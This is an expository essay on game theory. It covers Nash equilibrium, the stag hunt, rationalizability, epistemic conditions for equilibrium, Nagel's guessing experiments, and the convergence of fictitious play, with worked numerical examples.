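# Evolutionary game theory and the rational player: how strategies change through trial, error and copying

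## Games, payoffs and what a player can know about them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Examples include drivers picking a side of the road, firms setting prices, and two friends who each have to guess where the other went for lunch. The subject took shape in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. For some decades afterwards, game theorists mostly asked what fully rational people would do if they thought a situation through completely. Biologists developed evolutionary game theory in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, and economists later adopted it. Its models follow a population whose members repeatedly face the same situation. Strategies that do well become more common, because successful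 animals leave more offspring or because people copy success and drop what fails. A closely related field, the theory of learning in games, follows smaller groups of players who adjust to their own experience.

These approaches share the same basic concepts. John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy is a plan for playing the game. If everyone moves once, at the same time, a strategy is just an action. A payoff function gives the player's payoff, a single number, for every combination of strategies the players might choose. "Non-cooperative" means that the players act independently and cannot make binding agreements, though they need not be hostile.

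The meaning of a payoff varies between models. In most of economics, payoffs represent preferences, so a higher payoff means the player likes that outcome better. The player need not be selfish, since preferences may include concern for others or a moral principle. In biology, payoffs represent reproductive success. In laboratory experiments they are usually money, which the experimenter hopes will stand in for preference. Here, payoffs represent preferences throughout.

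### Two small games

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone, or catch a stag if all of them keep to the plan. If one hunter goes off after a rabbit, the stag escapes. The economist George Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, moved this "stag hunt" into a workplace. Each member of a team chooses high or low effort, and the team's output depends on whoever makes the least effort. If everyone works hard, output is worth 7 to each worker and the effort costs each of them 2, which leaves 5. Low effort brings in 3 whatever the others do. A worker who makes the effort while somebody else does not ends up with 0. With a team of two, one worker's payoffs are these, and the partner's are the mirror image:

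| Own effort | Partner chooses high | Partner chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 0 |
| Low | 3 | 3 |

The other game comes from a textbook chapter, *Introduction to evolutionary game theory*. Two people have agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to say where, and neither can reach the other. There are two restaurants, A and B. Both people want above all to eat together, and both like B better:

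| Own choice | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

This is a coordination game because the players' interests agree and their only difficulty is matching each other's choices. The stag hunt is also a coordination game, but one of its strategies is safe whatever the other player does.

### Best replies and dominance

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a hard-working partner is high effort (5 beats 3), and the best reply to a slacking partner is low effort (3 beats 0). If the partner chooses high effort with probability *p*, high effort yields 5*p* on average and low effort yields 3, so high effort is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.6. In the lunch game, if the partner goes to B with probability *q*, B yields 2*q* on average and A yields 1 − *q*,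 so B is the better choice if *q* is above one third. Choosing B, which can lead to the better outcome, therefore requires less confidence in the partner than choosing A, whereas high effort in the stag hunt can earn more but requires more confidence than low effort.

These thresholds depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If low effort paid 4 instead of 3, each worker would rank the outcomes as before, but the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. When probabilities are involved, payoffs must therefore show how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. Economists call such payoffs cardinal. They still do not show whether one worker's 5 is worth more than another's, and standard game theory makes no such comparisons between people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. This will matter for models in which players copy whoever seems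 to be doing better, because copying involves comparing players' payoffs.

A player can sometimes choose without any view about what the others will do. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the other players might do. Neither game above has a strictly dominated strategy, but the stag hunt gains one if a worker who slacks while the partner works hard receives 6 instead of 3. Low effort then strictly dominates high effort, because it gives 6 rather than 5 if the partner works hard and 3 rather than 0 if the partner slacks. Both workers therefore slack and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both worked hard. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. To reject a strictly dominated strategy, a player needs to know only her own strategies and payoffs, not the other player's payoffs, rationality or plans. In the original stag hunt, she can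 calculate the figure of 0.6 from her own payoffs, but she cannot work out *p* from them.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both players work hard and another in which both slack. In the lunch game, both may go to A or both to B. The worse equilibrium in each game still meets the definition. If everyone expects A, for example, going alone to B earns 0, however good the food.

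Each game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies. If the partner goes to A with probability two thirds, A gives an average payoff of 2/3 × 1 and B gives 1/3 × 2. These are equal, so any mixture of the two is a best reply, including the same two-thirds mixture. When both players mix in this way, they miss each other four times in nine and get 2/3 on average, less than in either of the other equilibria. This equilibrium is also unstable, because if one player becomes even slightly more likely to go to B, the other's best reply is to go to B for certain. In the stag hunt, the corresponding mixture puts probability 0.6 on high effort and gives an average payoff of 3. Mailath points out that a mixed strategy can also describe a population, in which no individual randomises but two thirds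 of the people in town go to A and one third to B. Evolutionary models mostly rely on this reading.

Mixed strategies are there because some games have no equilibrium without them. Let two people each show a coin, one of them winning if the faces match and the other if they differ. Whatever the two faces are, somebody would rather have shown the other side, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. His proof takes any combination of mixed strategies and works out, for each pure strategy, the gain *g* that the player would make by switching to it (zero if there is no gain). It then replaces each probability *c* with

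(*c* + *g*) / (1 + the sum of that player's gains),

which moves weight towards the strategies that would have done better. If both lunch partners start at fifty-fifty, each earns 0.75 on average. Restaurant B alone would pay 1, a gain of 0.25, and A alone would pay only 0.5. The probability of B therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75/1.25, or 0.6.

A theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous transformation of this kind leaves at least one combination unchanged. Every gain must be zero at that combination. A player's least profitable strategy among those in use can never beat the player's average, so its gain is zero, and its probability would shrink if any other strategy offered a gain. Since no player can gain by switching, the players are in equilibrium. The transformation is a device of proof, and the theorem does not show whether people who start from another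 combination will ever reach equilibrium.

Mailath illustrates the gap with Bruce and Sheila, two members of the team in his example. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone else to, while Sheila slacks because she expects everyone else to slack. Each choice is a best reply to that player's expectations and belongs to some equilibrium, but the two choices together are not an equilibrium because both expectations are wrong. Equilibrium thus requires players to choose well given their expectations and those expectations to be correct, and the payoffs bear only on whether players choose well.

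### One-shot, repeated and recurrent games

Experience is an obvious source of correct expectations, but "playing the game repeatedly" can mean two different things. A one-shot game happens once, so the players have no past to learn from and no future to consider. In a repeated game, the same players meet several times and can respond to one another's past moves. A strategy is then a complete plan for every possible history. For three lunches, one strategy is to go to B the first time, and after that to go to B if the partner went there last time and to A otherwise. The payoff is the sum over all the rounds, often with later rounds counting for less. Traditional game theory treats the series as one large game that is played once, because the players could submit their plans in advance and have robots carry them out.

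In a recurrent game, the same situation comes up repeatedly but with different partners. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studied a recurrent game in which the players for each round are drawn at random from a large population and each knows a little about what others did in earlier rounds. *Social Learning in Recurring Games* (1997) describes a close variant in which different groups play in turn and each group receives public information about the groups before it.

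The difference changes what a sensible player should do. In a repeated stag hunt, a worker may choose high effort after a bad week to encourage a particular partner, giving up something now for a better response later. In a large population, next week's partner will not have seen that effort, so it brings no such benefit. Learners in a recurrent game can therefore reasonably consider only the present round. Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019) assume this in their models, where people in large populations learn from what they see without trying to influence their opponents' future play.

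The literature does not clearly separate the two cases. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, divided the field into evolutionary models, with large populations, and learning models, in which a small fixed group plays a repeated game. But in many of the learning models, players follow simple, short-sighted rules and ignore their influence on their opponents, even though they meet the same ones every time. To understand any result about "repeated" play, one has to know who meets whom and whether the players look ahead.

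### Three ways of knowing one's own preferences

So far the players have known the payoffs, but people outside textbooks seldom do. Mailath argues that in most situations people do not know they are playing a game. They have a rough idea of their surroundings, their options and the possible outcomes, and they rely on rules of thumb.

The claim that a player "knows her own preferences" can mean at least three things. She may know which outcomes she prefers. The worker, for example, prefers sharing in a team success to having a quiet week, and a quiet week to exhausting herself for nothing. She may know her full payoff function, which links every combination of strategies to those outcomes. In that case the worker also knows that output depends on the least effort anyone makes. Or she may know only her realised payoff, meaning how well the last round went for her.

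Suppose she works hard one week and receives 0. If she knows the payoff function, she can infer that her partner slacked, since a hard worker receives 0 only in that case, and she knows that low effort would have given her 3. If she knows only which outcomes she prefers, she recognises a bad result, but she cannot tell whether her effort, her partner or bad luck produced it, or what low effort would have given her. If she knows only the payoff she received, she cannot yet tell whether 0 is a bad result, because she has no other payoff to compare it with. If she slacks every week, she receives 3 whatever her partner does, so she can never learn from her payoffs alone anything about her partner or what high effort might bring.

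Models differ in which of these kinds of knowledge they assume, often implicitly. To calculate a best reply, a player needs the payoff function and some estimate of what the others will do. A player who copies others needs much less. Mailath writes that players who imitate "need know only what was successful, not why it was successful." But even success can be hard to observe. Block and colleagues warn that seeing other people's wealth, status or apparent happiness is far from seeing their actual payoffs. A copier must also assume that what suits someone else will suit her. In the simplest learning models that Sandholm describes, players look only at their own past payoffs and choose a strategy more often the more it has earned them. The animals in the early biological models inherit a strategy rather than choosing one, so what they know of their own payoffs makes no difference to the result.

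Two explanations of equilibrium correspond to these assumptions. In the traditional one, as Fudenberg and Levine (1998) describe it in *The Theory of Learning in Games*, players reach equilibrium through analysis and introspection when the rules, everyone's payoff functions and everyone's rationality are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end). Fudenberg and Levine's alternative is that equilibrium emerges in the long run as players who are less than fully rational grope towards what is best for them. Analysis and introspection could in principle lead to equilibrium in a game played only once, but they require players to know a great deal before they start. Adjustment can begin with far less knowledge, provided that players face the same game, or a similar one, often enough to learn from it.

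## From 1944: play worked out by reasoning alone

Players need to know a great deal to work out a game before anyone has moved. According to Bicchieri's *Rationality and Indeterminacy* (2009), von Neumann and Morgenstern held that players could infer the best strategy for everyone if the structure of the game and the players' beliefs, motives and rationality were common knowledge. Players' preferences are not listed separately because the theory builds them into the payoffs. This view led to the expectation that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium, which Bicchieri calls the central dogma of game theory.

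### Where the payoffs come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived payoffs from a person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Textbooks now usually state four axioms about such preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
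- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a mixture of L with any third lottery to the same mixture with M in place of L.

We can use the worker in the stag hunt to show how numbers follow from these axioms. She ranks a shared success above a quiet week, and a quiet week above wasted effort. By continuity, some probability of success makes her indifferent between a certain quiet week and a gamble between success and wasted effort. If that probability is 0.6, we can assign 1 to success, 0 to wasted effort and 0.6 to the quiet week. If she is then offered a coin toss between success and a quiet week, independence lets us replace the quiet week with the gamble she finds equally good. The toss is therefore as good to her as a gamble with a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of success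 and wasted effort otherwise. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of success, which is its expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

Multiplying by 5 turns 1, 0.6 and 0 into 5, 3 and 0, the payoffs in the table. Any scale would do, because multiplying all of a person's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, give this as a reason why one person's payoffs cannot be compared with another's, since the method uses only one person's judgements of indifference.

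The worker's threshold of 0.6 for choosing high effort therefore comes from her preferences. Working hard beside an uncertain partner is a gamble between success and wasted effort, and the 3 in the table represents the odds at which she would accept it. The assumptions about preferences come first and the utility function follows from them, as EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* also makes clear. One of these assumptions, completeness, is a strong one to make about somebody new to the job. She must already be able to say at what odds she would give up a quiet week for a success she has never experienced, and the axioms don't explain how she learned this.

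Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen add that payoffs must include everything that could affect a player's choice, apart from beliefs, and that the player knows them from the start. They show what this leaves out with the example of a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The baker, without knowing the route, decides whether to pay for a spray that smells of fresh bread. A dieter who comes past then decides whether to buy a bun. The standard analysis fixes the payoffs at the outset, when the dieter prefers not to buy one. The dieter therefore walks past without buying, and the baker never pays for the spray. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen find this implausible, since such manipulation often works.

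### Uncertainty about the other player

Common knowledge of everyone's payoffs is a strong assumption, especially for players who may have just met. John Harsanyi relaxed it in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. His players may be unsure of the payoff functions, the available strategies or what the others know, but each assigns subjective probabilities to the possibilities. A player's "type" sums up her private information, including her own payoff function. Harsanyi treats the situation as if a lottery had drawn the types before play began. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, but each player learns only her own type. This turns the uncertain game into a larger game with known rules, whose Nash equilibria give the equilibria of the original.

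Suppose some workers have the stag hunt payoffs and others are opportunists, who get 6 by slacking beside a hard-working partner. Opportunists slack whatever their partner does. If a partner is an ordinary worker with probability 0.7, and ordinary workers are expected to work hard, an ordinary worker gets an average of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from working hard and 3 from slacking. She therefore works hard, as expected. If the probability is only 0.5, working hard yields at most 2.5 on average, so everybody slacks, including pairs of ordinary workers who would both have preferred to work hard together.

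Harsanyi called the players' beliefs "consistent" if they could all come from one such lottery. He acknowledged that some games have no common lottery, and Part III of his paper shows that when one exists, it is essentially unique.

The player still knows her own payoffs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, whose framework builds on Harsanyi's types, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) acknowledge that a payoff might depend on circumstances that other players know and she does not. They therefore define the payoff as what she expects to get rather than what she actually gets. Since people always know their own expectations, a player then knows her payoff function by definition. A worker who cannot tell whether a project will exhaust her uses the payoff she expects on average. This is harmless in a game played once, because she has no later choice in which to use what she discovers.

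### How far reasoning goes

The prisoner's dilemma requires the least reasoning, because low effort strictly dominates high effort. If Bruce has the opportunist's payoffs and Sheila has those of the stag hunt, Sheila cannot decide from her own payoffs alone. But if she knows Bruce's payoffs and that he is rational, she can rule out high effort on his part, and her best reply is low effort. Larger games may need more steps, in which Sheila relies on Bruce knowing that she is rational, and so on. Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality allows any number of steps. Bicchieri notes that if this process leaves each player with a single strategy, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

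In the original stag hunt, neither strategy can be ruled out. Sheila can justify slacking because she expects Bruce to slack, which he would do if he expected her to slack, and so on. She can justify working hard in the same way. Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do, provided that the belief includes only strategies they could justify in the same way. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce developed the idea in separate papers in 1984. Bicchieri reports that they argued common knowledge of rationality guarantees only that players choose rationalizable strategies. Bruce may therefore work hard while Sheila slacks, although both are rational and this is common knowledge. Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are often too many rationalizable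 strategies to give clear advice or a clear prediction.

Information outside the payoffs may help players coordinate. The encyclopedia mentions Thomas Schelling's focal points (1960), solutions that stand out because of the strategies' names or the players' shared experiences. Talking beforehand may also help in the stag hunt, since the workers can reassure each other. But the usual models omit strategy names and shared histories, and a shared history is a form of past play.

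When players move in turn, reasoning can rule out some Nash equilibria. In one of Bicchieri's examples, a seller asks either 1 or 2 for something worth 3 to the buyer, who accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the seller asks 1 because the buyer plans to refuse 2. But a buyer asked for 2 would gain 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the threat is not credible. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection removes such equilibria by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from each point at which the rest of play is a game of its own. In this example, the seller then asks 2 and the buyer accepts.

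Theorists proposed many such refinements. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) wrote that it was easy to name at least ten rival equilibrium notions for games of this kind, each with a serious claim to be the right one. Bicchieri objects that the refinements don't coherently explain what to think when somebody departs from equilibrium, since the departure could be a mistake or a signal. None of these refinements settles how to play the stag hunt, where both workers move at once.

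### What players must know to be in equilibrium

In a published discussion of Binmore's later work, the economist Eddie Dekel recalled that before Bernheim and Pearce, few theorists seemed to realise that players can have common knowledge of their rationality and still fail to play an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger asked what conditions would be enough to ensure that they do.

Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if every player is rational, knows her own payoff function and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, and nobody needs to know anything about the others' payoffs or rationality. The problem is harder when players are unsure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' choices her conjecture. They interpret a mixed strategy as other people's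 uncertainty about a player, who in fact makes one definite choice.

For two players, their theorem requires mutual knowledge of both payoff functions, both players' rationality and both conjectures. This means that each player knows these things, but neither has to know that the other knows them. The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Any choice that Sheila thinks Bruce might make must be a best reply to his conjecture about her, because she knows that conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational. The same holds with the names reversed. Every choice that has positive probability in one player's conjecture is therefore a best reply to the other player's conjecture, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

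In Mailath's example, Bruce expects Sheila to work hard, and she expects him to slack. If she knew what he expected, she would know that he was going to work hard, so she could not expect him to slack. The theorem rules out this mistake by assuming that each player knows what the other expects.

With three or more players the conditions are stronger. Payoffs and rationality must again be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Harsanyi called this last condition consistency. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the result can fail if either requirement is dropped. In one, Rowena and Colin play the coin-matching game while Matt, whose choice doesn't affect them, either takes a sure 2 or bets that their coins match, which pays him 3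 if they do and nothing if they don't. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

But suppose Matt's information leads him to put probability three quarters on a match, while he still thinks each coin on its own is as likely to be heads as tails. The bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case like this where rationality is common knowledge and there is a common prior. All three players know one another's conjectures, and any two of them agree about the third. Their beliefs still do not form an equilibrium, because the conjectures are not common knowledge.

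These theorems assume much of what needs explaining about how people reach equilibrium. In the stag hunt, neither worker knew what the other expected, but the theorems begin with players who do know. Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and ask whether one can know what others think. Their example is a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has on customers' bargaining, and therefore what he expects of her. Those statistics come from earlier sales, so her knowledge rests on the kind of experience that one-shot reasoning was supposed to do without. Aumann and Brandenburger do not present their framework as a theory of why people act as they do: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." Dekel thought such work had shown that the assumptions needed to justify Nash equilibrium were implausible.

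### Choices or states of mind

All of these arguments take the payoffs as given, but theorists disagree about what a payoff represents. Binmore argues that it represents choices. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) explains that, on this view, one action has a higher payoff than another by definition if the player chooses it when the other is available. It would therefore be backwards to say that she chose the action because its payoff was higher. On the same view, anybody who cooperates in a supposed prisoner's dilemma has shown that it was some other game. This reading is appealing because it makes no claims about psychology and stops theorists from adding new motives halfway through an analysis.

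Lehtinen agrees that rational players defect in a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that somebody who cooperates must have had other payoffs. But Lehtinen denies that the choices people make within a game can define its payoffs, because a player chooses a strategy and never picks directly from the full list of outcomes. Each worker in the prisoner's dilemma would rather both worked hard than both slacked, but neither can choose "both work hard", so nothing either does in the game reveals that preference. Binmore asks what a player would do if he already knew the other's move. Lehtinen replies that this is a one-person decision problem, which is a different situation from the game.

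Lehtinen also argues that a theorist who explains behaviour as equilibrium play can observe only the equilibrium choices, so learns nothing about how players rank the other outcomes. This argument is weaker, because people in experiments often play out of equilibrium. The point about missing choices holds whether or not they do.

The stag hunt adds another difficulty, because a choice reflects beliefs as well as preferences. A worker who slacks may have the stag hunt payoffs but doubt that her partner will work, or she may be an opportunist who would slack whatever her partner did. To tell which, an observer would need to see her choices outside the game, such as in the gamble between success and wasted effort. Lehtinen notes that game theorists usually just assume the payoffs.

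The disagreement affects whether a player can be wrong about her own payoffs. She hardly can be if payoffs merely summarise her choices, but if they represent her state of mind, she may choose high effort and find that she dislikes the result. Later research on preferences discovered through experience allows for this possibility.

### A test with a guessing game

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by offering a simple money prize and seeing how far people reason about one another. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose numbers from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to the average multiplied by a known number *p* won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and people who tied split the prize. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each.

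When *p* is two thirds, the target cannot exceed 66.7, so a guess above 66.7 never does better than a guess of 66.7 and sometimes does worse. If everybody sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If everybody expects everybody to see it, the target cannot exceed 29.6, and so on down to 0. Each step requires another layer of belief about other people's rationality. Everyone guessing 0 is the only equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1. When *p* is four thirds, everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100 are both equilibria, and no guess is dominated.

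Nagel proposed a more modest account of the first round. Somebody who does not think about the others picks a number around 50. Somebody who expects that guesses 50*p*, and somebody who expects others to reason that far guesses 50*p*². The averages and the targets they imply were:

| *p* | People | 50*p* | 50*p*² | Average first guess | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
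| 2/3 | 67 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 | 80.2 |

Nobody guessed 0 when *p* was below 1, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. Most people avoided dominated numbers. Only 6 percent guessed above 50 when *p* was one half, and 10 percent guessed above 67 when it was two thirds. In those sessions, almost half of the guesses were close to 50*p* or 50*p*². In every session, only 6 to 10 percent of people reasoned three or more steps.

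The results do not show that the participants were irrational. A player who carried the elimination through to the end and guessed 0 would have been far from the targets, and the best guess was about two steps down. To win, a player needed an accurate idea of how far ordinary people reason, which common knowledge of rationality does not provide.

In later rounds the guesses moved towards equilibrium. When *p* was one half, 135 of 144 guesses were lower than the same person's guess in the round before, and more than half of the guesses in the fourth round were below 1. When *p* was two thirds, guesses fell more slowly, and only one person guessed below 1. When *p* was four thirds, 68 percent of people guessed 100 in the fourth round.

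The numbers people chose fell mainly because the starting point fell, not because people had learned to reason more deeply. Nagel tested this by counting steps down from the previous round's average instead of from 50. The most common depth was still two steps in every round, although in the last round with *p* at one half about a fifth of the players went beyond three.

Nagel found that a rule based on each player's own experience fitted better. Suppose the last average was 36 and a player guesses 27, which is 0.75 of it. If the new average is 30 and *p* is two thirds, the target is 20, or about 0.56 of 36. Her guess was too high, so the rule predicts that next time she will choose less than 0.75 of the latest average. Among players who had not won, an average of 73 percent of changes fitted this rule, compared with 58 percent for the alternative hypothesis that people simply choose an ever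 smaller fraction of the last average. The rule involves no theory of how others think, but the player must see the average, which is more information than she gets from her own payoff.

### Two routes to equilibrium

The difference between Nagel's first round and her later ones matches a distinction Binmore drew in 1987, which Bicchieri explains as two interpretations of Nash equilibrium. In the eductive interpretation, the game is a unique event, and players have to deduce what the others will do from what they know about the game and one another. In the evolutive interpretation, an equilibrium is a regularity that players are used to and expect others to keep to, and they judge their own behaviour by what they have learned from experience. Nash had already described something like the evolutive interpretation in 1950, with large populations gathering experience.

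Binmore wanted game theorists to represent players as computing machines and model how they think and reach an equilibrium. Dekel agreed that how players reach equilibrium deserved more study, but doubted that such models would avoid the reliance on intuition that Binmore criticised, because someone would still have to decide what kind of machine a person resembles. Dekel wanted work on rational players to continue as well, with weaker assumptions about what they know. He also questioned whether theorists who study evolutionary settings should keep treating preferences as fixed, which may be reasonable for a single game.

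## 1950 to 1993: equilibrium reached by repeated adjustment

Nash's version of the evolutive interpretation comes from his 1950 doctoral thesis, which gave two accounts of why people might play an equilibrium. In one, rational players who know the whole game predict one another's choices. This became the standard account, although Nash thought it "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation." He called the other the "mass action" interpretation, and textbooks left it out. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, that neither account appears in any of Nash's publications.

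### Experience in large populations

Nash imagined a population of people for each position in a game. In each round, one randomly chosen person from each population plays. He assumed that the share of each population using each strategy stays steady. The people need not know the structure of the game, or be able or inclined to reason about it at length. They only have to "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their own strategies.

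Because chance decides who meets whom, each strategy has an average payoff that depends on the share of people using each strategy in the other populations. People learn these averages from experience and then use only the strategies with the highest average. Every strategy in use is therefore a best reply to what the other populations are doing, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium. If 80 percent of workers in the stag hunt choose high effort, high effort pays 4 on average and low effort pays 3. Experienced workers would then all choose high effort, so the share could not stay at 80 percent. It can stay constant only at 100 percent, 60 percent or 0, which are the game's three equilibria.

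This argument assumes steady shares, so it shows that if behaviour settles down, it does so at an equilibrium, but not that behaviour will settle down. Nash also did not explain how people learn the average payoffs of strategies they have never tried.

### Fictitious play

George W. Brown proposed a definite process of adjustment while looking for ways to compute the solutions of games. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a report for the RAND Corporation, included procedures meant for digital computers. In 1951 he published one of them under the name "fictitious play". In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each strategy so far, treats these frequencies as a forecast of the opponent's next move, and plays a best reply to the forecast.

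If Sheila has worked hard *h* times and slacked *l* times, Bruce's forecast that she will work hard is *h*/(*h* + *l*). In the stag hunt he works hard if the forecast is above 0.6, and she applies the same rule to him. Players need a starting record, which may consist of imaginary rounds. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, interprets the starting frequencies as a prior belief and the number of imaginary rounds as the player's confidence in it.

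Suppose Sheila starts with a record in which Bruce worked hard twice and slacked three times, so her forecast is 0.4. Bruce starts with a forecast of 0.8, which may rest on a short record (four high, one low) or a long one (eight high, two low). The table gives each player's forecast and choice in the first five rounds:

| Round | Bruce, short record | Sheila | Bruce, long record | Sheila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
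| 1 | 0.80, high | 0.40, low | 0.80, high | 0.40, low |
| 2 | 0.67, high | 0.50, low | 0.73, high | 0.50, low |
| 3 | 0.57, low | 0.57, low | 0.67, high | 0.57, low |
| 4 | 0.50, low | 0.50, low | 0.62, high | 0.63, high |
| 5 | 0.44, low | 0.44, low | 0.64, high | 0.67, high |

With the short record, Bruce gives up on Sheila just before she would have started working hard, and both slack from the third round onwards. With the long record, he keeps working hard for one more round, and both work hard from the fourth round onwards. In either case, every later round confirms their forecasts, so neither player changes again. The opening forecasts are the same in both cases, but the equilibria differ because Bruce is more confident in his forecast when the record is long.

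Bruce and Sheila each know their own payoff function from the beginning and use it to calculate the figure of 0.6. They learn only about each other, and for this they need to see the other's moves but not know the other's payoffs. What they earn along the way doesn't affect their choices. With the long record, Bruce earns 0 three times running and still works hard, because he still expects to earn more that way on average. His persistence wins Sheila over, but he doesn't intend this, because a fictitious player considers only the present round.

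### Where it converges, and how fast

Brown conjectured that his method would solve zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. She measured distance from equilibrium as the gap between two average payoffs to the first player. One is the highest average the first player could have had by using a single strategy against the opponent's record. The other is the lowest average to which the opponent could have held the first player by using a single strategy against the first player's record. The gap is zero only in equilibrium, and Robinson proved that it shrinks towards zero whatever the players' starting records.

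Her proof builds up from smaller games to larger ones. She divides play into long stretches and tracks the total gap, before it is averaged over rounds. If some strategy is never a best reply during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds, so the total grows very little. If every strategy is a best reply at some point in the stretch, none can have fallen far behind the others, so the total has a limit that depends on the length of the stretch and not on how many rounds came before it. The total therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the average gap shrinks to zero.

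Establishing how fast the gap vanishes took much longer. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after *t* rounds the gap is at most of the order of 1/√*t*, so cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it depended on an adversary choosing between tied strategies. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved the conjecture without relying on ties, using a game with ten strategies for each player in which the gap shrinks only at the order of 1/∛*t*.

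Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they built a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 strategies for each player in which the gap shrinks as 1/*t*^(1/*k*). With *k* = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They built these games by enlarging rock-paper-scissors step by step, and they checked the proof by computer. Robinson's theorem still holds in these games, but it does little to explain how people come to play an equilibrium if they would need that long.

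Even where the gap vanishes, the players' behaviour may not settle. Suppose Sheila wins 1 from Bruce if their coins match and nothing if they don't, and Bruce can pay her 1/4 instead of showing a coin. In equilibrium he always pays, and she may choose heads with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Moon proved that in games of this kind, a player who starts with no record of past play approaches the range of equilibrium frequencies but never settles on one of them, however she breaks ties.

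Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where each outcome can be given a number, the potential, that rises whenever one player alone switches to a strategy that pays that player more. The stag hunt is an example. Its potential is 2 if both workers choose high effort, 3 if both choose low effort and 0 if they differ. When one worker switches, the potential changes by the same amount as that worker's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved convergence for games like this in 1996, but convergence can again be slow. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) constructed two-player games with identical payoffs for both players where the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

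Convergence here means that the frequencies of the players' choices converge. Suppose Bruce and Sheila want to meet for lunch and like restaurants A and B equally. Bruce starts with half an imaginary observation of Sheila at B, and she starts with half an imaginary observation of him at A, so he goes to B and she goes to A. Each now has a full observation of the other at the restaurant they didn't choose, so they swap the next day and swap back the day after. They never meet, but each goes to A and B with frequencies that approach one half, which is the mixed equilibrium. If they really randomised with equal odds, they would meet on half of all days.

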